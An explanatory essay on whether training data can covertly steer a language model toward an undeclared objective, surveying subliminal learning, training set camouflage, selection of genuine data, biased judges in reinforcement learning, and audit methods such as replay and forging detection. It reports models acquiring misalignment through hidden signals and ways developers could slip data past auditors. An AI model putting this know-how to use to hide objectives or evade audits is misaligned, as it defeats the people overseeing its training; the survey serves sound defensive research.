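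So an objective that is not provably hidden may still escape an auditor. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) states that standard auditing of the data would miss the signal that passes from teacher model to student model. It also reports a linear correlation between the gradients of such data and the teacher's steering vectors, which are directions that experimenters add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. An auditor who has the model as well as the data, and knows which direction to check, may therefore detect a signal that reading the data alone would miss.

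A signal in the data also does not guarantee that the student model will respond to it. According to *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the bottleneck is shifting the student's internal activity enough during fine-tuning to overcome its existing tendencies, rather than getting the signal into the data. Some models in those experiments seemed largely resistant, although the researchers could not rule out that they had used the wrong training settings.

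### When the learner is the receiver

One way to supply the missing receiver is to give up the key. *Training Set Camouflage* (Sen, Alfeld and colleagues, 2018) defines a version of the prisoners' problem in which Bob, the receiver, is a standard learning algorithm that everybody knows.

Alice, the developer, has a secret classification task, such as telling photographs of women from photographs of men. She also has a public pool of examples for a harmless cover task, such as telling oranges from apples. She picks a training set from the pool so that Bob, after ordinary training on it, will make as few errors as possible on the secret task. Eve, the auditor, sees the training set and blocks it if it doesn't look like a random sample from the pool. Bob shares no key with Alice. He only needs to know which fruit corresponds to which sex, which is a single bit. The hidden content is the classifier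 he ends up with, so there is no text for him to decode.

Eve uses a two-sample test to check whether two sets of data could plausibly have come from the same source. Sen and colleagues used a version called maximum mean discrepancy, which searches a large family of functions for the one whose average differs most between the two sets. Eve raises the alarm if this difference is larger than chance would explain, and she accepts a false alarm rate of 5%. In their experiments, Bob learned the secret tasks much better from Alice's training sets than from random ones, and Eve's test did not flag Alice's sets.

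The scale was very small. Bob used logistic regression, a simple method that learns one weight for each feature of the input. Each image had 2,048 features and each text had 300, computed in advance by existing models. The training sets had between 2 and 500 examples. A language model in training has billions of weights and learns its own features, so the result does not carry over directly.

It does show that the developer has to give up being hidden from every efficient test. Alice knows Eve's test and chooses her data to pass that one. Eve knows everything Alice knows except the secret task, so she could train Bob herself. If she then happened to show him photographs of women and men, she would see that he could tell them apart. Training on this data does teach Bob a complete undeclared task, but nothing proves that an auditor can't detect it. Steganography has a proof that the hidden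 message is undetectable, but it doesn't make the training run respond to that message.

Sen and colleagues also explain what would make Eve stronger. Her test has more power when the pool is larger and when Alice must send more examples, because chance differences between samples shrink as the samples grow. Going from 500 examples to a million would shrink them by a factor of about 45, the square root of 2,000, if Eve had a reference sample of similar size. But a bigger file also gives Alice more to choose from, and the experiments do not show which effect would be larger at that scale. The test also works better with fewer features. Eve can detect more by accepting more false alarms, but she would then block more honest data. Tasks with three or more classes are much harder for Alice, because she has more trouble finding a suitable cover task.

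They advise Eve to assume that Alice knows the test. A secret test would help for a while, but an auditor who uses it on many files will struggle to keep it secret. Fresh audit data is easier to keep from the developer. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) found in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a developer who knows the audit data in advance can prepare training data so that an honestly trained model passes an audit it should fail. They prove that a certificate can be trustworthy if the auditor tests the model on data independent of both the model and its training data. This helps with properties the auditor has chosen to measure, such as accuracy or fairness, but it would not show Eve that she should try photographs of people.

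### No theorem covers an ordinary large training run

No published theorem shows that a dataset can pass every efficient test and also steer an unmodified training run of a large language model towards an undeclared objective. No published theorem shows that an auditor can always detect such steering, either.

*Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025) proves that when poisoned data carries a secret mark, a detector using a random key instead of the right one will, on average, give marked and benign data the same score. This result covers only the average score of one kind of detector. Marked and benign data could still differ in other ways, and a test that doesn't use a key might detect one of those differences. The guarantee is therefore much weaker than that of Hopper and colleagues, whose theorem covers every efficient test but assumes a receiver with the key.

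The closure lemma also limits what future theorems could show. If the data is indistinguishable from honest data, and the training run is efficient and does not contain the key, then the trained model can't differ from an honestly trained one in any way that someone without the key could measure. A proof of hidden steering would therefore have to assume that the training run contains the key or that only people who hold the key can measure the effect.

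## Traits carried by data that never mentions them

No theorem settles whether ordinary-looking data can steer an ordinary training run, so the question has to be tested by experiment. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025) that a language model can acquire a preference for owls from lists of numbers. *Nature* published the work in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

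### Owls in lists of numbers

The experiment starts with two copies of the same model. One copy, the teacher, gets a system prompt (an instruction placed before every conversation) that tells it to love owls. The researchers ask the teacher to continue short lists of numbers, and a filter discards any reply that contains anything but numbers. They then fine-tune the other copy, the student, on the remaining lists, without the system prompt. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, in many wordings, it names the owl much more often than before.

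They compared the student with the original model and with a student trained on numbers from a teacher that had no system prompt. The second comparison rules out the possibility that training on numbers in general makes a model like owls. The result held for several other animals and for trees.

Misalignment, a more worrying trait, also passed from teacher to student. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Cloud and colleagues used such a model as a teacher, and its students became misaligned even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the training data. *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, a news report by Hughes, takes its headline from one student's answer.

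In another version, the misaligned teacher wrote step-by-step reasoning for mathematics problems. The researchers kept only the reasoning that reached the correct answer and showed no sign of misalignment. The student still became misaligned, while students of ordinary teachers did not. This case is very close to the arithmetic file, since an auditor who checked every solution would have found them all correct.

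To test whether the filters had missed something, the researchers read many of the examples themselves, asked language models to classify them, and put examples into a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the trait without training. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait. Shuffling the numbers within each reply destroyed the effect, as Hadley and Gultepe point out, so the signal did not depend only on how often each number appeared.

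Changing the student gives better evidence. Number lists from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed a student based on the same model but not one based on Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. If the lists contained something like a code word for "owl", any capable model should have been able to learn it. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier model.

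The traits were simple and the mechanism was unclear, both of which a press summary from Nature Asia lists as limitations. Researchers have since studied both points a good deal, with some disagreement.

### What a single training step guarantees

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if the teacher and student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small step of gradient descent on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the prompts were about.

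The reason is easiest to see with a squared-error loss. Suppose the teacher's own training changed the shared starting weights by a small amount Δ. Its outputs on the student's training prompts then change by about JΔ, where J is a table of the rates at which each output changes with each weight. The student, trained to match those outputs with step size η, changes its weights by

δ = η JᵀJΔ

and the overlap between the two changes is

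Δ · δ = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, and it moves towards the teacher whenever Δ had any effect on the outputs for those prompts. If Δ was a gradient descent step on some other loss, such as one that rewards flattery, then the student's step also lowers that loss a little, even if its prompts contain only numbers. With different starting weights, the teacher's and student's tables differ, so the overlap is no longer a square and can be positive or negative.

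The theorem gives the direction of the student's change but no useful estimate of its size. For example, suppose a model has only two weights, a and b, both starting at zero. Its answers about animals depend only on b, and its output on number prompts is a + 0.01b. The teacher raises b to 1, so its output on number prompts rises to 0.01. A student that takes one step with learning rate η = 1 to match this output reaches a = 0.01 and b = 0.0001. It reproduces the teacher's numbers almost perfectly but acquires only a ten-thousandth of the teacher's animal preference.

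With more varied data, the student can acquire the whole preference. Suppose there is a second type of number prompt, on which the output is a − 0.01b. Only the teacher's weights fit both types, so a student that keeps training will eventually match them. With plain gradient descent and half the step size, it needs about 10,000 steps to acquire 63% of the preference.

Real experiments also differ from the theorem. They take many training steps, and the student usually sees words or numbers sampled from the teacher's output, not the full set of probabilities. In the owl experiment, the preference comes from a prompt, so the teacher's weights have not changed. Still, given the theorem, the effect is hard to dismiss as a quirk of language models. Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated it in a small image classifier, where a student learned to recognise handwritten digits without training on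 pictures of digits or on the teacher's scores for the digit classes.

### Where the signal is

The effect depends on the two models sharing a starting point, but that does little to explain it. To find out what the models need to share, Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The transfer became 1.9 times stronger in a Gemma model and 1.3 times stronger in a Llama model. Noise should have weakened it if the teacher's numbers reflected meaningful associations, such as between cats and the number nine. The researchers conclude that accidental connections in the weights play a key role, but they do not rule out other factors.

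One possible source of such a connection is the model's vocabulary. A language model computes scores for tens of thousands of tokens from a few thousand internal numbers, so it cannot raise one token's score without affecting others. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zur and colleagues found that raising the probability of "owl" also raised that of "087", and that prompting a model with "087" could make it favour owls. On this account, a teacher model prompted to favour owls writes certain numbers more often than usual, and a student model that learns to write those numbers comes to favour owls too.

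The entangled-token account has not held up well. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), Schrodi and colleagues removed the entangled tokens from the training data and still found the effect. They traced the signal to what they call divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. At most positions, an owl teacher and a cat teacher would continue a list the same way, so those positions contain no information about which teacher wrote it. Leaving the divergence tokens out of the loss mostly removed the transfer.

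*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) provides independent support, using a general method for estimating how much each training token influenced the finished model. For most animals, the tokens it identified as influential were mostly divergence tokens. Training only on the other influential tokens did not reproduce the effect. The match between influential tokens and divergence tokens was weaker for OLMo, another open model.

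### What the student learns

Divergence tokens explain where the signal is in the data, but not why a few unexpected digits change a model's answer about animals. Blank and colleagues propose that fine-tuning builds a steering vector into the student's own weights. They measured the average change that the teacher's system prompt makes to the model's internal activity, and the average change that fine-tuning makes to the student's. The directions of these two changes became steadily more alike during training. In a student trained on numbers from an unprompted teacher, the similarity stayed at about 0.1, on a scale where 1 means identical directions.

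They then removed the direction from the teacher while it generated its numbers, and nearly all of the transfer disappeared. Adding the direction to an unprompted teacher produced data that transferred the trait. Reversing the student's change along the direction it had learned removed more than half of the trait.

If a trait travels as a steering vector, traits that steering cannot produce should not transfer. Steering had no effect on the original model for four of the 16 animals tested (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), and, as predicted, none of the four transferred.

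Hadley and Gultepe disagree in part. In their experiments, students imitated a steering vector only if the researchers had used one to bias the teacher. Students of prompted teachers acquired the preference at least as well but showed no such vector. Some of the conflict may come from how each team defined the vector. Blank and colleagues measured it while the teacher was reading number prompts, whereas Hadley and Gultepe took theirs from the prompt "Tell me about" followed by an animal's name. But Hadley and Gultepe also tried to train a steering vector directly on a prompted teacher's numbers, and that failed too, so the different definitions probably don't explain all of the conflict. Blank and colleagues do not claim that steering vectors explain everything.

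A comparison on the same data supports the steering account more than the vocabulary account. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how much each of 30 teacher traits raised each of 30 possible answers in twelve settings, then tested which simple measurements matched this pattern. The effect of adding the teacher's prompt direction to an untrained student correlated with the pattern at between 0.35 and 0.81. Correlations for two measurements based on entangled tokens ranged from −0.13 to 0.44, and most were close to zero.

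These accounts partly describe different stages of one process. A prompt shifts the teacher's internal activity, which changes a few of the numbers the teacher writes, and a student with nearly the same weights can fit those numbers by shifting its own activity in the same way. Researchers still disagree about how often a single direction summarizes that shift well.

### Is it an artefact of cheap fine-tuning?

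In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular way to fine-tune a model with fewer computing resources. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each table of them, built by multiplying two thin tables whose width is called the rank. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, a rank-8 correction has 64,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million.

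Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at middle ranks, weak at very low and high ranks, and absent when they trained all the weights (full fine-tuning). Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer under full fine-tuning. This would have reassured an auditor, since a rule against low-rank training would have removed the problem.

In November, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) challenged this reassuring result in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, noting that the earlier comparison had used the same learning rate (the size of the training steps) at every rank, although lower ranks need larger steps. When each rank had a suitable learning rate, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on about 25,800 lists from a teacher model that favoured cats, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared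 with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

Fully fine-tuned students did not acquire the preference at that scale, but they did when trained on orders of magnitude more lists than a rank-2 student required. The lists had to be new, because repeating a small set did not have the same effect. Penalties that keep the weights small or close to their starting values, which engineers often use to limit unwanted changes, made the transfer stronger.

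Feng and colleagues suggest that all of these choices favour simpler solutions. A student can memorise the lists if it has plenty of freedom and there are few of them. Otherwise it has to find something they have in common, such as the teacher's preference. The team presents this as a hypothesis, but the observation about data is a concern for an audit of the arithmetic file, which has a million different exercises, far more than most of these experiments used.

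Researchers also disagree about whether transfer requires an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight and is used in most language-model training. Blank and colleagues found no transfer without one. They explain that the signal is small but consistent, and that a few weights with very large gradients obscure it under plain gradient descent. In the two-weight example, an adaptive optimiser would not need thousands of steps to move b, because it would scale up the small gradient. According to Feng and colleagues, Nief and colleagues did get transfer with plain gradient descent. Feng and colleagues also got it when they used more data.

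The reply did not refute another of Nief and colleagues' findings, that the trait often appears only if the system prompt in use matches the one in the training data. The table gives the highest rate, across all the ranks tested, at which students of a wolf-loving teacher named wolves. The original model named wolves 8.9% of the time.

| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen's prompt | Tested with no text | Tested with ChatGPT's prompt |
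|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's standard prompt | 50.4% | 13.1% | 19.9% |
| ChatGPT's prompt | 1.0% | 13.3% | 97.9% |
| No text | 2.6% | 19.9% | 19.1% |

The student in the middle row named wolves almost every time under one prompt and almost never under another. An auditor who questioned it under Qwen's standard prompt would have concluded that it disliked wolves. For a tester, this is much the same as a backdoor, even though nobody set out to install a trigger.

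Results also vary between teams, and nobody has fully explained why. Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, while Hadley and Gultepe got one version of that model to name the target animal almost every time. Hadley and Gultepe used three times as many lists and searched for good training settings first. Failing to find the effect in one set-up is therefore weak evidence that it would not occur in another.

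### Choosing among genuine examples

In all of these experiments, a biased teacher wrote the data. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) showed that choosing which examples to include from an existing dataset, without writing or altering any of them, can produce similar effects. An auditor therefore can't rule out these effects just by checking who wrote the data and refusing anything from an untrusted model.

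Their explanation starts from a regularity in how language models assign probabilities. For a response r to a prompt p under a system prompt s,

log Pr(r | p, s) ≈ ⟨φ(s), ψ(p, r)⟩

Here φ(s) and ψ(p, r) are lists of roughly 10,000 numbers each, and the brackets mean multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. The relation is called log-linear because the logarithm of the probability is linear in each list. The equation is a strong claim because 10,000 is very few compared with the number of possible instructions and responses. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, their notes on a lecture by team member Abhishek Shetty, Syla and Li (2026) report that earlier measurements support the equation for a range of modern models. Untrained models lack this structure, which emerges during pre-training.

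The argument needs two more assumptions, which Syla and Li describe as a working hypothesis. The first is that fine-tuning mostly changes the model's default position, the value of φ when there is no system prompt, and leaves ψ nearly unchanged. The second is that ψ is roughly the same in different models.

Under these assumptions, each training example shifts the default position in some direction, and the whole dataset shifts it in the direction of their sum. An instruction such as "you love owls" also corresponds to a direction. An example about tax returns or sorting algorithms will overlap slightly with the owl direction, positively or negatively, only because two long lists of numbers are rarely at exact right angles. These overlaps may largely cancel in an ordinary dataset, but they accumulate if they tend to have the same sign.

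As with the biased coin, a lean too small to see in one example can outweigh random variation in a large file. Suppose each example pulls the model about one unit towards owls or away from them, with an average lean of 0.02 units towards. Over 10,000 examples, the lean adds up to 200 units, against random variation of about 100. Over a million examples, it adds up to 20,000 units, against random variation of about 1,000.

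This also explains the lists of numbers. A teacher with an owl prompt tends to write lists that are slightly more probable with that prompt than without it, so on average the lists lean towards owls. The argument also applies to data that no teacher wrote, so Aden-Ali and colleagues tried selecting data instead. They used preference data, in which each example pairs a better and a worse response to the same prompt, and filtered out examples directly related to the behaviour they wanted. Models trained on the selected subsets developed preferences for particular animals, answered in a foreign language although all the data was in English, or took on the persona of an evil ruler.

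*Training Set Camouflage* had already shown that selection could teach a simple classifier a secret task. The newer result applies to language models and to broad behaviour, and it weakens several of the auditor's defences at once. Every example can be genuine and have a public source that the auditor can confirm. Having the declared model write the data again would not help, since no model wrote it for the purpose. If the auditor has the full pool that the developer chose from, they could train on a random subset of the same size instead, but that would lose the benefit of honest quality filtering.

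Unlike the effects of the number lists, these effects also reached models of other families. This fits the assumption that ψ is roughly universal. Ordinary text probably draws on associations that most language models share, while random numbers depend more on the particular weights of one model. So a developer who uses selection may not need to match the data to the exact model being trained, but an auditor's stand-in model is also more likely to show the effect.

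Some cases of transfer between model families can be explained. In a variant known as phantom transfer, a teacher model with a secret preference answers ordinary instructions, and a filter removes every answer that seems to refer to the preference. The remaining data can still influence unrelated models. Feng and colleagues report that later investigators found subtle traces of the preference in the text, which people and language models could often identify by reading it. In their own tests with number lists, Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between base models.

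The log-linear account is an approximation, and it predicts the direction of a change better than its size. Aden-Ali and colleagues note that selection may work less well on ordinary fine-tuning data than on preference data, because the examples are less diverse and all train the model towards the declared task. The arithmetic file is data of that kind. When Feng and colleagues repeated the selection experiments, the result depended on a setting that keeps the student close to its original behaviour, and they saw no transfer when that setting was low.

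### Traits in a judge's scores

Much of a modern model's training now uses reinforcement learning instead of a fixed file of answers. The model attempts a task several times, a scorer rates each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The scorer is often another language model, called a judge. The model being trained learns from its own text and one number per attempt, which might seem like too little information to pass on a hidden trait.

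In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested this in October with two small student models, of 1 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. For each prompt, each student wrote eight lists of invented words or numbers. The judge was a copy of the student's original model, but with a preference for one animal. It scored each list by the log of the probability it gave that list. Training then favoured the lists that scored above the average for their prompt.

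Training of this type changes a student in many ways unrelated to animals. The researchers therefore ran each experiment twice from the same starting weights, with judges that preferred different animals, and measured how far apart the two students ended up. Of 48 combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals, two failed a validity check, and 17 showed a transfer that met the researchers' statistical standard, always in the direction of the judge's preference. When the researchers removed only the part of the score on which the two judges differed, the transfer disappeared.

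The researchers could also see part of how the transfer worked. Judges of invented words favoured strings with letters from their animal's name, and judges of numbers favoured larger or smaller numbers, depending on the animal. The researchers detected no transfer when the judge came from the other student's model family. Those judges also had biases, but the lists they favoured did not move the student towards the animal.

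The effect was small. Kim and Choi say that a shift of 0.035 on their measure changes the relative probability of two animal names by a factor of about 1.07. In several of the 17 cases, the animals the student named did not change. The score was also unusual, since many judges in practice give a grade or choose the better of two answers. But the researchers later used judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and those dispositions did appear in the students' answers.

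For an audit, the judge is therefore part of the training material. The student learns from text generated during the run, so an auditor who approves the prompts and the script beforehand has seen neither the text nor the scores. A declared workload for reinforcement learning would have to include the judge's weights and system prompt as well as the code that calls it.

### Is a transferred preference an objective?

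Saying "owl" more often barely counts as a training objective. A goal such as pleasing the user must have a direction, meaning that a model with this goal should behave differently from one with the goal of annoying the user.

Amjith and colleagues tested whether students pick up the direction of a teacher's preference by comparing teachers that loved an animal with teachers that hated it. They asked the students, who had trained only on numbers, which animal they loved. The original model named cats in 8% of its answers. Students of a cat-loving teacher did so in 42%, and students of a cat-hating teacher in 39%. These students had acquired something closer to the topic of cats than to an opinion about them. When the researchers asked which animal they hated, one of the three students of the cat-hating teacher named cats in 60% of its answers, and the other two almost never did.

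The result differed for the colour crimson, which students of a crimson-loving teacher named as their favourite 65% of the time, compared with 3% for students of a crimson-hating one. So an attitude can transfer, but nobody can yet rely on this happening. Similarly, Kim and Choi found that their judges' preferences for large or small numbers mostly survived when "you love" became "you hate" in the system prompt.

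Transfer is also imprecise. For example, a teacher whose favourite colour was emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than that of "emerald". Across 900 tests with 30 possible answers each, Zhao and Zhong found that the teacher's own trait gained the most 24.7% of the time, compared with about 3% expected by chance. Many of the answers that beat it were closely related to it.

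The misaligned students of Cloud and colleagues are the best candidates for models that acquired an unapproved objective. Their harmful answers came up on questions unrelated to the training data and had a consistent character. But giving harmful answers is a disposition, and none of these experiments showed a student planning to achieve an undeclared aim or keeping one over a long task. Syla and Li suggest that such training mostly brings out tendencies already latent in the model. If so, flattery would be easier to transmit than an intricate secret plan, because every large language model already tends to flatter somewhat. There may be exceptions, since Amjith and colleagues mention other work in which students also acquired capabilities and backdoors.

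How large the effect would be in a real training run is unknown. The measured changes range from a few percent in relative probability to one answer almost completely replacing the others, and the large ones come from favourable conditions. In the number experiments, a single biased teacher wrote the whole fine-tuning set and the student shared its base model. The trait was often measured as a one-word answer to a question that invited it, which can understate the effect as well as exaggerate it. Feng and colleagues found that many of their students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, yet kept bringing up the teacher's animal in replies to everyday questions.

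## Steered gradients, forged datasets and what replay can show

Most of the strong effects in those experiments came from data made for a model the experimenters already had. A developer also has the model, and may be able to choose data during training while knowing the current weights. Because the gradient from a batch depends on those weights as well as on the data, the developer could then aim individual steps, which gives more influence than committing to the data beforehand.

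A model with a single weight, w, shows the difference. Suppose it predicts w × x, and its loss on an example (x, y) is half the squared error. With step size η, one step of gradient descent gives

new w = w − η x (wx − y)

If η = 0.1 and the example is x = 1, y = 6, a weight of 1 moves to 1.5, while a weight of 5 moves to 5.1. A developer who knows that the weight is 1 and wants it to be 1.5 can therefore choose this example. A developer who doesn't know the weight can't choose an example that will move it to a particular value in one step. But if the script repeats this example often enough, the weight ends up near 6 wherever it started.

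Nobody can solve for the right text this way in a model with billions of weights. But in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) optimised paraphrases of Wikipedia articles for a known model, GPT-2, so precisely that ordinary further training on them wrote a QR code into part of its weights. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues had earlier found that the order of the data alone could stop a model from learning or teach it behaviour that no example showed, as Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) describe in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*.

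### A record that an auditor can re-run

In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed Proof-of-Learning, a way for a model's owner to prove that they had trained it. During training, the owner saves copies of the weights, known as checkpoints, along with the data and settings used between them. A checker loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next and compares the results. The scheme was meant to catch thieves, who have the finished model but no record of its training.

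Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) adapted the idea to audits in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* and called the problem Proof-of-Training-Data. In this setting, the developer might cheat, and has the whole record and plenty of computing power. The developer gives the auditor a training transcript, which contains the data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. Choi and colleagues proposed an initial set of tests for these transcripts but did not prove that the tests are sufficient.

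The most reliable test is replay. The auditor starts from a recorded checkpoint W₀, trains on the data declared for that segment and gets weights Ŵ, which should match the next recorded checkpoint, W₁. The error is

‖Ŵ − W₁‖ / ½(‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W₁ − W₀‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the ordinary distance between two lists of weights. An error of 0.01 means that the replay missed the recorded weights by 1% of the distance that the weights travelled during the segment.

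Because replay is expensive, Choi and colleagues added a cheaper test that an auditor can apply to every segment. It relies on the fact that models briefly remember what they have just seen. For an example d and weights W, they define memorisation as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out data − loss on d

In a true record, M tends to jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d, and then fades. Invented checkpoints don't show the jump.

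Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for 18,000 steps. They then simulated several kinds of false record.

| False record | What gave it away |
|---|---|
| Two different runs joined together | A sudden jump in the weights, and no memory of the data from before the join |
| Invented checkpoints between two real ones | No jump in memorisation for the declared data |
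| Undeclared data added to one segment | An unusually large change in the weights, confirmed by replay |
| Some of the declared data left out | Too many declared examples that the model had not memorised |

The memorisation test failed completely on added data, because an auditor can't test for examples they have never seen. Replay detected the additions, which were 50% extra web text or 5% extra computer code within a single segment.

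The new tests take about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. They require four sets of loss calculations on 1% of the data, and each calculation takes about a third as much compute as a training computation, so the total is 4 × 1% ÷ 3. Replaying just one of the 18 segments would add another 5.6%.

How many segments an auditor should replay depends on how many may be false. If a share s of them is fabricated and the auditor draws k at random, the chance of drawing at least one is

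1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, found that detection rates roughly matched this formula in small networks, provided the trainer had committed to the record before learning which segments the auditor would draw. If a tenth of the segments are fabricated, 30 draws give a 96% chance of detection. If one in a thousand is fabricated, 30 draws give a 3% chance, and the auditor would need about 3,000 draws to reach 95%. Statistics that take little compute can't replace the draws. None of the statistical detectors Nguyen and colleagues tried could distinguish honest runs from fabricated ones that copied genuine statistics.

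Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, so the tests can't yet detect inserted backdoors or small copyright violations. They say the tests could also miss a small direct change to the weights, and that the tests don't apply to reinforcement learning because nobody can fix its data in advance.

Later work narrows the gaps between checkpoints. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record a fingerprint of the weights at every step. They combine the weights in fixed random proportions and hash the result, which reduces it to a short code. An undeclared update either shows up in the fingerprint or has to alter a great many weights, and altering so many makes it easier to catch by occasional replay. For a model with 2 billion parameters, this slowed training by at most 19%. The fast version relies on an obfuscated program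 that runs on the developer's own machine, and they assume that the developer can't tamper with it. I doubt that rival states would accept this. Cryptographic proofs of each step would avoid the assumption, but Liu and Sharma consider them too slow, citing a method that needs up to a second per update for a model with only 10 million parameters.

### Taking the weights away from the developer

A true transcript could still describe a run in which the developer had aimed every batch. Choi and colleagues try to prevent this by making the weights unpredictable until the data is final. Their method uses a cryptographic hash function H, whose output changes completely and unpredictably if the input changes by a single bit. The developer has to compute the random seed from the dataset itself:

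seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

Here d₁ to dₙ are the training examples, and r is a number the developer may choose so they can run several experiments on the same data. The auditor can recompute the seed, which determines both the starting weights and the order of the examples.

To aim a batch, the developer needs to know the weights the model will have when it reaches that batch. Those weights depend on the seed, which depends on the finished file. If the developer rewrites one exercise to improve its aim, the seed changes, and the exercise is aimed at weights the run will never reach. The developer could still try many seeds by changing r or moving a comma, but would have to train a model to test each one. An auditor could make this harder by choosing r after receiving a hash of the final dataset.

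This protects fine-tuning less well. The arithmetic run starts from an existing model's weights, so the developer knows them and the hash randomises only the order. The weights may also stay close to their starting values for much of a short run, and data designed for the starting weights would then still have roughly the intended effect. Thrush and colleagues' result is consistent with this. They optimised their text for GPT-2's published weights, and the effect also appeared with paraphrases of articles they had not used in the optimisation.

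When training starts from scratch, the hash makes it very hard to reach one particular set of weights. Choi and colleagues argue this informally from symmetry. Reordering the units in a layer of a neural network, together with their connections, changes the list of weights but not what the network computes. A layer with 1,000 units has 1,000 × 999 × … × 1 orderings, and a random start is equally likely to lead to any of them, so the chance of ending near a chosen one is tiny. Simple linear models are an exception because every start leads to the same weights, as the one-weight example shows.

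But a developer who wants a flattering model doesn't need one particular set of weights, because all the reordered versions of a flattering model flatter users equally well.

### Data that works from many starting points

Choi and colleagues acknowledged a related gap in a footnote. Their defence would fail against data that produced a particular gradient at any weights a run was likely to reach. In 2023 they knew of no way to make such "transferrable" data.

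Later experiments have not produced data with that exact property. Their data changes a model's behaviour, which does not require the same gradient in every run. Ordinary data can also change behaviour from many starting points. French novels, for example, will teach French to almost any language model. Newer and more troubling evidence shows that some data can do this without its content revealing what it teaches.

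Gradient matching, a technique from image classification, already came close to hiding an unapproved objective in training data. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, describes the person altering the images as knowing the network's design and training procedure but not its weights. The altered images still affect networks trained from scratch. The benchmark that the paper follows uses 500 altered images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training pictures. The goal is to change the network's answer for a chosen picture, which is much narrower than giving a language model an undeclared objective.

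Subliminal learning from lists of numbers works best when teacher and student start from the same model, and the experiments did not depend on a special order of examples. Randomising the order would therefore do little to prevent it in fine-tuning. When training starts from scratch, deriving the starting weights from a hash of the dataset should help more, because the developer can't train a teacher from those weights until the dataset is final, and adding the teacher's output to the dataset would change the weights.

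Effects that reach unrelated models are harder to prevent this way, because a developer who uses data that produces them loses little by not knowing the weights. Selecting genuine examples can produce such effects, and so can the method introduced in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026).

The language-model experiments on selection started with pre-trained models, and untrained models lack the log-linear structure that may explain the effect. It is therefore still unclear whether innocent-looking data could steer a language model from random weights to an undeclared objective. For fine-tuning, the 2023 footnote no longer offers much reassurance to an auditor concerned with the model's behaviour.

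### Could other data have produced the same weights?

A developer might also train on one dataset and declare another afterwards, which researchers call forging. To pass a replay, the substitute data would have to lead to the recorded checkpoints.

Thudi and colleagues studied forging because of the right to be forgotten. If someone asks for their data to be removed, a developer might have to retrain its model without that data. A dishonest developer could avoid the expense by editing the training record to make it look as if the data had never been used.

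Their theorem starts from the fact that a batch's update is an average over its examples, and averages of large samples tend to be alike. Let μ be the average update for the whole source of data, σ² the total variance of the updates from single examples, and b the number of examples in a batch. Then

Pr(a batch's update is at least ε away from μ) ≤ σ² / (bε²)

Two large batches can therefore produce almost the same update even if they share no examples. Thudi and colleagues proved that, for any error tolerance above zero, the probability that one dataset can stand in for another from the same source approaches 1 as batches grow without limit.

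They also tried it on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. When they replaced batches to leave out one image, the error in the weights was below 10⁻⁴, and about 10⁻⁶ for large batches. They concluded that a training record can't prove a particular example was absent.

Whether an error of 10⁻⁶ is small enough to fool an auditor depends on how much honest replays differ from the record. Computers round the result of each addition, so a long sum depends slightly on the order of its terms, and graphics chips (GPUs) often add them in whatever order is fastest at the time. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured the resulting noise. For a similar digit classifier at the usual 32-bit precision, honest replays on the same type of GPU differed from the record by about 10⁻⁸, a hundredth of the 10⁻⁶ error.

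Suliman and colleagues then ran the known forging methods on four small models. When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times the largest noise they had observed in honest runs, both at 32-bit precision and in one 16-bit format. In bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit format, the noise was larger, and the forgery errors were only about 100 times as large as the noise.

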